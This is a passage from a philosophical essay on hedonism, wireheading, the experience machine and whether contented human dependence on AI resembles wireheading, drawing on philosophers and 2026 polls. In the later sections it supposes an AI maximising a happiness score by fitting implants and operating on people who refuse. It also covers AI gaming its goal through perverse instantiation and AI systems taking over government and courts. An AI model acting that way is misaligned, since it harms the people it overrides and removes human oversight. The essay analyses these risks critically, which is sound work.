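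Kraut thinks that the best human goods are of a higher order than the oyster's pleasures, so that enough of them is better than any amount of mild pleasure, just as a student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes any number of C papers. He offers no further explanation and thinks none is needed, because we know both kinds of experience and can judge. This is a reasonable view of Haydn's life, but a hedonist cannot hold it if something other than pleasure makes the higher goods higher.

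Crisp tried to reconcile hedonism with ranking Haydn's life above the oyster's by arguing that Haydn's life contains more enjoyment, however long the oyster lives. He imagines that someone who has just drunk a glass of lemonade and finished *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time might say that no amount of lemonade drinking could be as enjoyable as the novel was. Heathwood, in a review that shares the title of Crisp's book, *Reasons and the Good*, finds it almost inconceivable that a psychological quantity could behave like this. By Crisp's reasoning, all the great meals, massages and heroin highs in history might add up to less enjoyment than Heathwood will get from the next Mark Twain quotation he hears. Heathwood suspects that the reader of Austen really means that the novel was better or more important to her, which is what a critic of hedonism would say.

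Heathwood also notes that the oyster's life has two defects, low pleasures and no variety. Someone could spend millennia enjoying the same mathematical proof or the same witty line from Austen, and most of us would still rather be Haydn. Crisp's reply doesn't help with this case, which resembles one kind of hedonium. If the most efficient hedonium turned out to consist of simple minds with faint pleasures, Crisp could say that it contains less enjoyment than one good human life, but he couldn't say this if it replayed the pleasure of finishing *Pride and Prejudice* for ever.

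### Electrodes and illusions

None of these oysters is much like a wirehead, who has a human mind and feels intense pleasure. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, discussed wireheading directly in 1973, with Olds and Milner's rats in mind. He pictured the pleasure-seeker of the future as a bald man with several electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating, one for drinking and so on, and wondered whether all our ethical planning should lead to this.

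Smart's answer depends on the meaning of "happy". He thought that when we call people happy, we partly express a favourable attitude to their state, including to being in that state ourselves. People who dislike the idea of becoming the man with the electrodes may therefore refuse to call him happy, even if they agree that he is contented and enjoys himself. If Smart is right, the reductio reveals a difference in ultimate preferences between people who care only about how much enjoyment there is and people who also care what kind it is, but it can't prove either group wrong.

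Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is a better-known objection but a worse model of wireheading. Its user seems to have friends and adventures, and so has the rich and varied experience that the man with the electrodes lacks. The user lacks only contact with reality. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, sets out the argument in five steps, roughly as follows.

1. If hedonism is true, a person's welfare depends only on their pleasure and pain.
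2. If so, it depends only on facts about their psychology.
3. If so, a life of perfect illusion is no worse than a life that feels the same and contains no illusion.
4. But the life of illusion is worse.
5. So hedonism is false.

Nozick supports the fourth step with three reasons: people want to do things as well as experience doing them, they want to be a certain sort of person, and they want contact with something deeper than a man-made reality. Kraut points out that whether anyone should plug in is a different question, which depends on their circumstances. Someone in constant agony probably should, but the machine can't show undiscovered sea creatures to someone who wants to see them. The argument needs a comparison between two lives that feel exactly alike. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they already lived in such a machine. Roughly half said they would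 stay, which suggests that attachment to one's present life explains part of the usual refusal to plug in.

Less fanciful examples make the same point. Berkovski describes a man who never finds out that his wife is unfaithful. If his marriage feels as happy as a faithful one, a hedonist has to say that it is as good for him. Life is short enough that some real lies surely never come out or change how people behave, even if nearly all do.

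We can learn little about wireheads from these cases, because wireheads need not be deceived about anything. An example from Kraut is much closer to wireheading. Suppose you are looking forward to hearing a new orchestra with a famous sound, and someone offers to give you the pleasure of the concert without the sound. Kraut thinks you would be deeply disappointed, because the sound was a large part of what made the experience good. A hedonist can answer that disappointment is unpleasant, so a listener who felt it would not be getting all the pleasure of the concert. But the offer still seems poor even if the pleasure would remove the disappointment.

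### Whether to trust the reaction

People who try to imagine being a mollusc probably picture something cold, dark and dull. Plato instead specifies a life of the greatest pleasures, and a life of pure bliss could not be boring, because boredom is unpleasant. People also tend to judge these lives from the outside. A man slumped in a chair with wires in his head looks pitiable, but someone listening to a symphony with their eyes shut may not show any enjoyment either. A hedonist will say that if we could spend five minutes inside the wirehead's mind, we would stop feeling sorry for him.

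Mill's test for ranking two pleasures was to ask people who had known both. Nobody can apply it here, because nobody has known both ordinary happiness and perfect, steady bliss. Even if someone came back from wireheading and begged to return, that would be weak evidence that the bliss was better, because electrodes can make people want something without liking it.

The reply has force against Plato's mollusc and Smart's man with the electrodes, but not against McTaggart's oyster, whose pleasure really is faint. It also fails for the deceived husband, whose life is pleasant and easy to imagine from the inside. People think he is badly off because of something he can't see. A hedonist who insists that only the inside view counts is assuming what is in dispute.

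Another strategy, which Crisp recommends in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is for hedonists to admit that the experience machine seems bad and then explain why it would seem so even if hedonism were true. People who aim directly at pleasure tend not to find it. A chess player who keeps checking whether the game is fun can't get absorbed in it. Someone who thinks that chess, reading and friendship matter apart from the pleasure they bring will probably get more pleasure. So hedonists should expect people to hold this belief, and even be glad that they do.

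In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Crisp adds an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who cared about accomplishment for its own sake would have hunted and built more successfully, and would have won other people's esteem. We might therefore value accomplishment whether or not it is good in itself. Smart had similarly suggested that, because humans owe their survival to intelligence, it isn't surprising that they prefer complicated pleasures to simple ones.

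An explanation of this kind undermines a belief only if we would have held it even if it were false. Evolution also explains why people believe, correctly, that cliffs are dangerous. The more serious difficulty is that the explanation also applies to the belief that pleasure is good. An animal that saw nothing good in pleasure and nothing bad in pain would soon have starved or burned. If a belief's usefulness to our ancestors is enough to discredit it, then the judgment that pleasure is good, on which hedonism depends, is discredited too.

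In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (2016), Crisp disputes an evolutionary argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, and maintains that the egoist's principle is no more or less open to debunking than the principle of impartial benevolence. A critic of hedonism can similarly argue that belief in the value of accomplishment is no more or less open to debunking than belief in the value of pleasure.

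The best hedonist answer I know of is Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's argument in *The Feeling of Value* that goodness is part of how pleasure feels.

On her view, we know that pleasure is good by experiencing it, much as we know what red looks like by seeing it, and not through an intuition that evolution might have given us. Evolution can explain why sugar pleases us and mud doesn't, but that doesn't affect whether the pleasure is good.

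This answer depends on a felt-quality theory of pleasure. If it works, it shows that pleasure is good, but hedonists also need to show that nothing else is. Kraut also appeals to experience. He thinks that parents who count their relationship with their children among the best things in their lives are judging from experience, and he concludes that pleasure is one good ingredient of experience among many. Introspection doesn't obviously favour Rawlette over Kraut.

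In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz (2021) uses the elusiveness of pleasure to argue against hedonism. Dietz argues that rational people don't desire what they believe to be undesirable, so those who thought only pleasure was desirable for its own sake would desire nothing else for its own sake. But if pleasure comes from satisfying desires for other things, as Joseph Butler suggested in 1726, these people would get very little of it. Dietz thinks that, other things being equal, we should reject a theory of value if rational people who believed it would have trouble getting what they took to be valuable. A hedonist can deny this, since a belief can be true and still be bad for the people who hold it. Dietz also allows that some sophisticated forms of hedonism escape the objection.

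If a wireheading electrode could produce pleasure without any earlier desire, hedonists could get plenty of pleasure while wanting nothing else, and Dietz's objection would no longer apply. But Crisp's defence would also be harder to maintain. The belief that friendship matters apart from pleasure is useful while friendship is one of the best sources of pleasure. Once a reliable electrode is available, the belief keeps people from greater pleasure, and a hedonist has to advise them to give it up.

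Hedonists can also object that nobody should trust intuitions about billion-year lives or minds very unlike our own. This seems right, and it counts against relying much on McTaggart's oyster or on a galaxy of hedonium. But the case against hedonism doesn't require such long lives. If the oyster's pleasure were a tenth as intense as a human's, its total pleasure would exceed that of an eighty-year human life after 800 years. A wirehead with a human brain and much more intense pleasure could exceed that total within an ordinary lifespan.

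### Hedonism with conditions attached

Some philosophers have tried to change hedonism so that it no longer favours the experience machine. Fred Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude that people take to states of affairs, such as the fact that they have written a novel, and suggests that a pleasure could count for less if its object isn't real. Berkovski states the rule along these lines, where $I$ is the intensity of the pleasure and $W$ is what it adds to welfare:

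$$W = \begin{cases} I & \text{if the object is real} \\ nI & \text{if it is not, with } 0 < n < 1 \end{cases}$$

If $n$ is 0.1, a novelist whose pleasure has an intensity of 10 gains 10 units of welfare from a real book and 1 unit from an imaginary one. The machine could still give the novelist more welfare than the real book does by making the illusion more than ten times as pleasant.

Berkovski thinks this is no longer hedonism, and adapts an objection Moore made against Mill. If two pleasures are equally intense and one adds more to welfare because its object is real, then the object's reality matters to welfare too, and pleasure isn't the only thing that does. Feldman answers by making the object part of the pleasure, so that the two novelists have different pleasures. Berkovski compares this to redefining "desk" to mean a desk together with the phone on it, which wouldn't show that the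 phone was ever part of the desk.

The rule also doesn't discount the pleasure of wireheading. Berkovski imagines eating what seems to be a delicious cheesecake and later learning that it was made of chicken. Someone who enjoyed the cheesecake itself was deceived, but someone who enjoyed only the taste was not, because the taste was real. A wirehead who enjoys a sensation, and knows that it comes from an electrode, is in the same position as the person who enjoyed only the taste. So is a piece of hedonium that likes its own sensation. Feldman has other versions in which a pleasure counts for more when its object deserves it. These could count the wirehead's pleasure for less, but they make value depend on the worth of the object as well as on the pleasure.

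On Berkovski's reading, Wayne Sumner holds that happiness determines how well a person's life is going only if the person is well informed and autonomous. To be well informed, they must not be mistaken about anything that would change their verdict on their own life. To be autonomous, they must have examined their values critically, which someone raised to accept servitude may never have done. The deceived husband is not well informed, but a wirehead who chose the electrode after long reflection, with all the facts, could meet both conditions.

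Berkovski complains that the conditions are ad hoc because they give the verdicts people want about deception and indoctrination without explaining why information and autonomy should matter if happiness is what benefits us. They also leave it unclear how well life is going for someone who doesn't meet them. The complaint that Feldman and Sumner are not really hedonists is partly about a label, which doesn't affect whether their theories are true. But anyone who adopts one of these theories no longer claims that only how a life feels can make it better or worse.

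### Wanting more than pleasure

A different argument against hedonism, familiar among people who discuss how to program an AI, begins with a harsher version of Nozick's machine. Neuroscientists offer to give you pleasure beyond any orgasm for the rest of a very long life, which you would spend in deep space, launched at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could ever disturb you. Most people decline because they want to travel, have good sex and help the people they love.

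People could be wrong about what they want, so the argument then draws on neuroscience, which distinguishes wanting from liking. In one experiment, rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives immediately wanted intensely salty water, though they had never found it pleasant before. Since animals, including humans, can want things they have never enjoyed, it would be a mistake to assume that a superintelligent machine could give people everything they want by maximising their pleasure.

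That conclusion is sound, but it refutes only psychological hedonism. Wanting something does not make it good for us. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves its users with a very strong desire for another dose every morning. The drug is free and never runs out, so they can satisfy that desire every day of their lives. Hardly anyone would think this gives us a reason to start taking it. To infer what benefits people from what they want, the critic needs a desire theory of welfare that can explain what is wrong with Parfit's drug.

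People's refusal to be fired into space may still count against hedonism in another way. Crisp quotes Aristotle's remark that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire". If people want to help their friends because they think doing so is worthwhile in itself, their refusal expresses a judgment about value. That judgment is evidence against hedonism, but the experience machine already supplied the same evidence, and the neuroscience doesn't strengthen it.

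### The price of keeping hedonism

Even without the oyster, the billion-year lives or any deception, a hedonist has to compare Haydn's life with eighty years of intense, steady bliss in a chair, in perfect health, with nothing to do and nobody to talk to. If the chair contains more pleasure, the hedonist must say it is the better life for the person in it. Stephen Darwall has suggested that what is good for someone is what we ought to want for their sake if we care about them. A hedonist who accepts this must also say that loving parents who could choose either life for their child ought to choose the chair.

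Some hedonists will say that without contradicting themselves, and they can add that rival theories have awkward consequences too. A desire theorist may have to approve of John Rawls's brilliant mathematician who, with full information, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Pluralists may have to say that knowledge and friendship benefit a person who finds them tedious. A hybrid theory, on which such things benefit us only when we also want or enjoy them, avoids that problem and still lets us rank Haydn above the chair. But it lacks the simplicity that makes hedonism attractive, and its defenders must explain why only some enjoyable things are on the list.

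So the extreme cases make hedonism harder to accept, but they don't prove it false. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, observes that many people think Nozick's example refuted hedonism and every other theory based only on mental states, and warns that its implications are more complex. Crisp considers it unsound to dismiss hedonism after a brief look at the example. The reaction against the chair is still evidence. The hedonist replies give us reason to trust it less but not to ignore it, and a hybrid theory can accommodate it with less difficulty.

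Rejecting hedonism also leaves open whether anything outside our experience is good for us. Kraut rejects hedonism but still believes that everything good for us lies within our experience. Someone who shares that view can turn down both the electrode and the life of a piece of hedonium, because there is so little in either to experience, and still have no objection to a life inside Nozick's machine that is as rich as one outside it.

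## Whether dependence on AI is a milder form of wireheading

People in contented dependence have plenty to experience, so the objection that wireheading leaves so little to experience does not yet apply to them. Critics who call their life a milder form of wireheading could mean that it lacks some of the same things to a lesser degree, or that it would turn into wireheading over time. Either claim could be true without the other, just as a mole can turn into a cancer without already being a mild cancer, and a mild case of flu usually stays mild.

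### What each kind of life keeps

The table compares seven lives by six things that people might miss. The entries describe typical cases, and several are open to dispute. In an AI-assisted life, people use AI heavily but can still overrule it or do without it. The wirehead here is the person in the chair, not one of Gómez-Emilsson's energetic and sociable wireheads.

| Life | True beliefs | Real relationships | Activity of one's own | Control over one's life | Control over the collective future | A continuing person |
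|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Within limits | A small share | Yes |
| AI-assisted life | Mostly | Yes | Yes, with less drudgery | Within limits | A small share | Yes |
| Contented dependence | Mostly, but little grasp of how society runs | Yes | Yes, but nobody relies on it | In private matters | None | Yes |
| Life on feeds optimised to hold attention | Patchy | Few | Little | Yes, but weak in practice | A small share, rarely used | Yes |
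| Experience machine | Few | No | Only apparent | Mainly before plugging in | None | Yes |
| Wireheading | Possibly | No | No | Little or none | None in practice | Yes, with little going on |
| Hedonium | No beliefs at all | No | No | None | None | Doubtful |

These lives can't be ranked on a single scale. A wirehead may know exactly what is happening, while the user of Nozick's machine is wrong about nearly everything. Unlike people in contented dependence, someone who scrolls all day in a democracy still has a vote that counts, but probably has fewer friends than they do. Contented dependence and wireheading overlap most clearly in the column for the collective future.

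That column hardly describes an individual life. In a country of 200 million voters, each person's share of control is already tiny. If AI systems took over the government, each voter would lose almost nothing, though the voters together would lose all of their control. A lone wirehead, by contrast, gives up friends, work and play, while the neighbours go on governing themselves as before.

### Whether the loss is the same in kind

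One way to find out what people dislike about a life is to imagine restoring something it lacks and see whether they still object. Suppose a wirehead feels no craving, can switch off the stimulation at any moment and is free to vote. Most people who objected to wireheading would probably still object, because the wirehead still does nothing and sees nobody.

Suppose people in contented dependence regain control. AI systems still do the same work, but enough citizens understand it to overrule them, and could take it over within a few years if they had to. Daily life is otherwise unchanged. Much of the objection disappears, because this is now an AI-assisted life. Loss of control seems to explain most of people's dislike of dependence, but much less of their dislike of the chair.

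The comparison with wireheading is stronger for activity. People in contented dependence can breed roses, play in string quartets and raise children, but no one would go hungry if they stopped. Whether this is a loss depends on whether an achievement has to matter to other people to be worthwhile. A commenter on *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post about opinion polls, suggests that most people need to feel that they contribute to society, or at least that they can support themselves, but also thinks that climbing a mountain or being the best footballer in town would be as satisfying as ever in a world without scarcity.

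A surgeon would lose more than the footballer. If machines operate better than any human, surgeons can still practise on simulated patients because they enjoy it, but they no longer save anybody. That is a real loss, and it partly resembles the wirehead's. Still, it would be odd to want real patients to do worse so that surgeons would be needed again.

People who depend on AI would still have some kinds of knowledge. Anyone who wanted to could learn quantum physics, and an AI tutor would make it easier. But people would not understand how their own society works, and this is closely connected with their loss of control.

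Love and friendship look safest, but Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks even these are uncertain, and finds hardly any satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once AI has permanently displaced human labour. Much of friendship does consist of help, such as looking after someone's children or talking them through a divorce. If an AI system did these things better and was available at any hour, friends would have fewer occasions to rely on each other. They could still enjoy each other's company, as people do now when neither needs anything.

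Dependence on AI takes away some of what wireheading takes away. It removes collective control and makes much activity less important, but it can leave love, play and most knowledge intact. People who think self-government is the most important thing in a human life may reasonably see a strong resemblance, but those who object to wireheading because it is lonely and empty have little reason to see one.

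### A life spent on feeds

A population could keep its freedoms and still lose most of the other things in the table. Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, worries about AI futures that are "just kind of blah" rather than horrible dystopias. One of Brennan's examples is the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, based on the writer Clara Collier's description, which draws on the memoirs of the courtier Saint-Simon. Saint-Simon spent most of his life in litigation over questions such as which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and what magistrates could wear on their heads in front of dukes. Courtiers went to see Molière's plays mainly to find out who else was there.

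Versailles is a precedent for contented dependence because its courtiers lived in luxury while the king turned over much of the government to talented commoners. But the courtier Saint-Simon wasn't contented. He despised the king, partly for giving commoners this role, and Collier describes his dignity as "constantly outraged". One courtier's memoirs are slight evidence, but they suggest that comfortable people with no public role may still be miserable.

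Brennan's other example is closer to wireheading. In it, AI systems produce endless short videos, pornography, gambling, soap operas and posts designed to make people angry. Each feed is made for one person, so people who do meet have little to talk about. The feeds select for whatever keeps someone scrolling, which may be quite different from what they feel good about afterwards.

People who scroll may want the next item without much liking it, as some of the patients with electrodes wanted stimulation, so a hedonist can agree that this is a poor way to live. It would be harder to pity someone whom scrolling delighted all day.

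When Brennan raises this worry, friends reply that people can simply choose something better. They say they would learn blacksmithing, hike among the redwoods or stage *Iphigenia in Tauris* with a reconstruction of the original music, and that anyone who would rather scroll has a "skill issue". Brennan answers that these friends are unusually curious, driven and nonconformist, and that they are abandoning everyone who needs some help from society to find a good way to live.

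It also assumes that people know what the alternatives are. One of Brennan's early readers asks what will happen to children whose parents find it easier to put them in front of a "toddler hypnosis machine" than to talk to them. Such children might grow up finding real people difficult because friends, unlike an AI companion, don't always say what they hope to hear. They might never learn to enjoy parties, even though they would be free to go to them.

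Brennan considers the charge of imposing West Coast intellectual tastes on everybody else, and replies that moralists have agreed for thousands of years that people find most meaning and happiness in loved ones, simple pleasures and satisfying work. Brennan admits that many of the same moralists would condemn Brennan's own life as a trans and polyamorous person, but Brennan likes that life. This is a good distinction, but it limits the argument to people who would be happier doing something else. The argument gives no reason to interfere with someone who loves the feed and has tried the alternatives.

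Feeds can exist without an AI government, and a society that still governed itself could regulate them or teach children to live without them. A society dependent on AI would have to rely on its AI systems to do this.

### The argument from small steps

Another argument connects ordinary life to wireheading through a long series of changes. An app chooses someone's route to work. Later it drafts their awkward letters, then picks their doctor, their children's school and their candidate for mayor. An implant relieves their depression, and a later model removes ordinary bad moods and then boredom. They go out less, since they feel just as good at home. After several hundred steps they are lying in a chair with a wire in their head, though no single step seemed harmful.

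Someone could conclude that the chair is harmless too. Critics of dependence are more likely to argue that, since the chair is terrible and life did not suddenly become terrible at any point, some of what is wrong with the chair must already have been present when people came to depend on AI.

Häggström (2014) makes a related argument in *Superintelligence odds and ends I* that a series of apparent improvements could lead to wireheading. Nearly everyone would reject a future in which people lie in bed with electrodes in their pleasure centres, and Häggström thinks this is because the people in it would have nothing to strive for. So we want a future, F1, in which people have something to strive for, which means that something is missing from F1. Let F2 be the same future, except that people have the missing thing. F2 must be better, or the thing would not have been worth striving for. By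 the same reasoning F3 is better than F2, and the series may quickly end at the electrodes. If it does, no future would satisfy us, and even a superintelligent AI that wanted to act on our values would have nothing acceptable to offer. Häggström does not know how serious the problem is.

The weak point is the step from F1 to F2. A climber wants to stand on the summit, but a helicopter ride there would not give her what she was striving for. Supplying the missing thing also removes the effort to get it, so F1 and F2 differ in two ways. A commenter on Häggström's post similarly suggests that what is good for us may be the whole sequence of thinking about our goals, working out how to reach one, running into unexpected trouble, getting through it, succeeding, and looking back on how we have changed. Removing the trouble may make the sequence worse.

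The other version of the argument treats a harm that is too small to notice as no harm at all. Suppose each of 1,000 steps removes 0.1% of whatever is still good in a life. The share left at the end is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Almost two thirds has gone, though each step was too small to feel. Noon is very different from midnight even though there is no sharp boundary between day and night. Similarly, the chair can be terrible even if none of the steps towards it was.

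The same arithmetic seems to support the critics. If contented dependence comes at step 200, about 82% of the original value remains, so dependence would be a mild case of whatever is wrong with the chair. But this assumes that every step removes some of the same thing. If the first 200 steps take away control and the rest take away friends, work and conversation, then dependence comes early in the sequence that leads to wireheading but is not a milder form of it.

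A self-governing country could also legalise mood implants and end up with most of its citizens wireheaded, even if its elections stayed competitive until almost all voters had lost interest. Almost any two things can be connected by a series of small steps, so the existence of a series shows very little about how alike its members are.

The harm of a step can also depend on which steps other people have taken. If one engineer forgets how to run a power station while thousands of others remember, it does not matter much. But when the last one forgets, people can no longer manage without the AI, and judging each engineer's loss in isolation would miss this difference.

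### How a system told to maximise happiness could arrive at electrodes

Even if dependence differs from wireheading, it might lead to it. Bostrom calls it perverse instantiation when an AI achieves its goal in a way that fits the wording but defeats the purpose. In one of his examples, which Häggström repeats, an AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into constant smiles, whatever their mood.

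Happiness is hard to specify as a goal for an AI, even though asking for it looks safer than asking for smiles. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. Defining it as the enjoyment of human potential only replaces one high-level idea with others. The definition has to end in things a computer can use, such as mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers.

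Suppose the programmer settles for a brain measurement that runs from 0 to 100 and tracks pleasure well in ordinary life. The AI cures diseases, improves housing and introduces lonely people to one another, and the average reading rises from 55 to 75. Further gains are slow, because people get used to comforts, fall out with their friends and grieve for their parents. But an implant can raise a person's reading to 100 and keep it there. Every point counts equally towards the AI's goal, so it has as much reason to fit implants as it had to cure diseases. If some people refuse, the average stays below 100, which gives the AI a reason to change their minds or operate on them anyway.

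Calling this outcome perverse assumes that people want more for themselves than pleasure. If the measurement is accurate and hedonism is true, the patients are as well off as they could be. If the implant produces craving instead of pleasure, or raises the reading without affecting how anyone feels, even a hedonist should be appalled.

AI developers rarely face the problem in the form Bostrom described in 2014. Large language models learn from human writing how people use the word "happiness", and their answers can reflect the fact that most people would not want the implant. But a company may still train or select its systems by a cruder standard, such as how long users stay or how highly they rate a conversation. A company that was very effective at making users stay longer might end up producing Brennan's feeds.

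AI systems could drift towards wireheading people even without the goal of maximising happiness. Someone with a house, a garden and a love of travel uses far more resources than someone lying in bed with an implant, so systems told to keep people content with as few resources as possible would have a reason to prefer the implant. A modest target might not prevent this. An AI that had to keep every contentment reading above 70 could leave people in their gardens, but illness or bereavement would sometimes push a reading below 70, and an implant would be the surest way to stop that.

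### What could stop the drift

People in a self-governing society could close the first wards of blissful patients after seeing them. In contented dependence, the only institution that might close them is something like the parliament whose members never reject a proposal. The AI systems could present accurate figures showing that patients with implants were happier than everyone else, and members who disliked the policy would have no way to run the hospitals differently.

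Any pressure towards wireheading has to come from the AI systems' goals, from cost or from what people want, rather than from loss of control itself. Without that pressure, people might go on enjoying ordinary pleasures, such as their gardens, for ever. But if it exists, dependence removes one of the main defences against it.

Some people favour giving up that defence. Teslo describes a view common in San Francisco called "handover", in which humanity entrusts its future to an AI it believes to be benevolent. On Teslo's reading, the blogger Scott Alexander favours a version in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Whether anybody was wireheaded would then depend entirely on what the AI valued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, opposes handover and praises an OpenAI post against it. But he expects very strong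 pressure towards handover once superintelligence exists, and warns that ruling it out does not amount to having a plan.

People's stated preferences could limit the drift if AI systems respected them, but someone has to decide which preferences count. Portenoy's patient asked her family to limit her access to the stimulator and soon afterwards demanded it back. A rule that counted only what people wanted before treatment would settle her case. It would be less help with children who grew up among contented wireheads and wanted implants, because they would have that preference before treatment.

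A law could forbid implants except as medical treatment. If AI systems also ran the courts, the law would protect people only as long as those systems treated it as binding, and a broad definition of illness could allow implants for boredom. Lawmakers could try to write a ban that no court could reinterpret, but later generations would then be unable to change it even if they found a good reason to.

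The remaining possibility is to give AI systems broader aims than happiness. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) presents an interview with Claude about how it would govern if people handed it power. Claude rejects maximising happiness, partly because happiness has no common unit and partly because people want to do things, not only feel as if they had done them. It proposes that disease, poverty and violence should not push anyone below a certain minimum. Above that minimum, an AI ruler would protect "the room for chosen difficulty", such as a risky climb or years spent mastering an instrument. A ruler with these aims would have little reason to wire people up against their will. But a model's answers in an interview are weak evidence of how a far more powerful system would act.

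The commenter who defended striving as a whole sequence also warned that a more complex theory of the good is harder to give an AI without perverse instantiation, where the AI meets its stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend. An AI that had to provide challenges as well as comfort might fake the challenges. For example, it could send people up mountains with hidden safety nets or hold fiercely contested elections to offices with no power.

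### What the Blue Rose poll found

Stated preferences can protect only people who have them, and Americans seem to have strong ones. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% opposed a world without work, while 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. It also reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. When asked, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

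One question was about a life very close to contented dependence. Koenfucius describes it as a blissful life like that of well-cared-for pet dogs, free from material worries, with AI systems handling almost every job and decision. Two thirds of respondents rejected it.

With 2,000 respondents, chance would normally shift a result by only about two percentage points either way. The question's wording is a bigger problem. An owner can neuter a dog, sell it or have it put down, and many people would find the comparison insulting however pleasant the life was. More of them might have accepted the same arrangement if the question had likened it to a long, comfortable retirement.

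Small changes in wording can greatly change how people answer questions like these. *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes a poll that asked Americans whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, as much as they wanted, and still live well, with robots doing the rest. 51% were in favour and 25% were opposed. The author suspected that the robots had put people off and tried a version in which goods appeared by magic and nobody lost anything. Support fell to 38%, with 34% opposed. A third version gave everyone ten times their current income, and 39% thought that would be good, though opposition fell to 19%.

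The author was unsure what to make of this. One commenter suggested that people distrust any offer that sounds too good to be true, as they would distrust a genie who might twist their wish. Another knew people who answer "no" to a hypothetical question when they think the situation is impossible. Respondents to the Blue Rose poll may have had similar doubts about bliss under AI rule. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. People with that worry would not easily believe that AI systems would look after them.

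The broader preferences also appear in surveys other than the one that asked about dogs. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that a poll by a different organisation, AP-NORC, found that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports an earlier Blue Rose survey of 12,000 people, in which most respondents thought that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Young people and non-voters were keener than others on a world where they could just pursue their interests, but fewer than 30% of them thought it would be a good thing.

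Teslo interprets the new poll as a rejection of "AI gone right", and suggests people sense that these futures would take away the leverage they have through their work and their place in institutions. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the poll as evidence against hedonism. Leverage helps people protect themselves, so someone who fears losing it may expect the bliss to stop when the AI systems' priorities change, and a hedonist would share that fear. Only respondents who believed the bliss would last and still turned it down judged that a happy life without control lacks something.

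A better survey could try to separate these groups. It could compare dependence on AI to the life of a pet for some respondents and to retirement for others, and check whether they accepted that the happiness would last. It could also ask which of two lives would be better for a stranger's child, or have people imagine that they already lived in contented dependence and could take back control by giving up some happiness. If many would stay dependent, attachment to the familiar probably explains part of the refusal, as it seems to with the experience machine.

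Even a perfect survey would only show what people judge to be good. Suppose pollsters asked the same questions a century from now of people living in contented dependence, and 90% said that they liked their lives and would hate to govern themselves. If the majority in 2026 were enough to show that such a life is bad, the majority in 2126 would be enough to show that it is good. On the question of consent, the present majority's view should count for more, because people today could still refuse to give up control, while their descendants in a dependent society could not take it back.

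## Whether the extreme cases discredit the defence of dependence

Defenders of contented dependence argue that people living under AI would feel as good as people do today, so nothing of value would be lost. Critics can reply that the same reasoning applies to wireheading. Wireheaded people would also feel as good as people do today, so the argument implies that nothing of value would be lost if everyone spent their life in a chair with a wire, a conclusion most of its supporters reject.

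Hedonists hold that two beings who feel the same pleasures and pains are equally well off, as Bramble (2016) puts it in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*. On this view, a gardener with real friends is no better off than someone whose electrode produces exactly the same feelings, so hedonists can't answer the wireheading objection by pointing out that the wirehead has no friends.

The charge that the hedonist defence would also justify wireheading doesn't show that dependence on AI is bad. Suppose a doctor calls a patient healthy only because the patient feels well. People with early cancer often feel well too, so the doctor needs a better test, though the patient may still be healthy. Likewise, anyone who accepts dependence but rejects wireheading has to find a difference between them other than how they feel.

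### Accepting wireheading as well

A strict hedonist can say that wireheads have lost nothing either. Bostrom, who is not a strict hedonist, asks readers not to dismiss wireheading too quickly in *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life after technology has solved every practical problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, safe wireheading limits how badly such a future could go, because people who found nothing else to do could still live in perfect bliss. They might walk through the woods at sunrise feeling as if their first child had just been born and they had just discovered relativity.

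This reply is consistent, but it creates a new problem for a hedonist who adds up pleasure across all beings. If dependence is good because of its pleasure, we should ask how much pleasure there could have been instead. In the earlier example of a world with 1,000 units of resources, contented humans produced 100 units of pleasure and hedonium produced 5,000, so contented dependence would achieve 2% of the pleasure possible.

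On a cosmic scale the shortfall is far larger. Forethought's *Better Futures* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Total hedonists should think this utopia a terrible waste. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that nobody would otherwise put the other galaxies to very good use. A gamble with a 0.001% chance of the best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction would have about 200,000 times the expected value of that ideal society.

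A total hedonist who says that contented dependence loses nothing compared with today must also accept that it falls almost as far short of what was possible as extinction would.

This verdict does not depend on who is in charge. A self-governing humanity that stayed on Earth would fall just as far short. If AI systems kept people comfortable on Earth while turning the other galaxies into hedonium, a total hedonist would have little objection. On this view, dependence is a catastrophe only if the AI systems leave most of the universe unused or fill it with things that feel little or no pleasure.

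A total hedonist may still prefer self-government because it keeps other possibilities open. If a dependent society would always produce 100 units of pleasure, while a self-governing one had a 1% chance of eventually choosing hedonium and would otherwise also produce 100, self-government would have the higher expected total:

$$0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 149.$$

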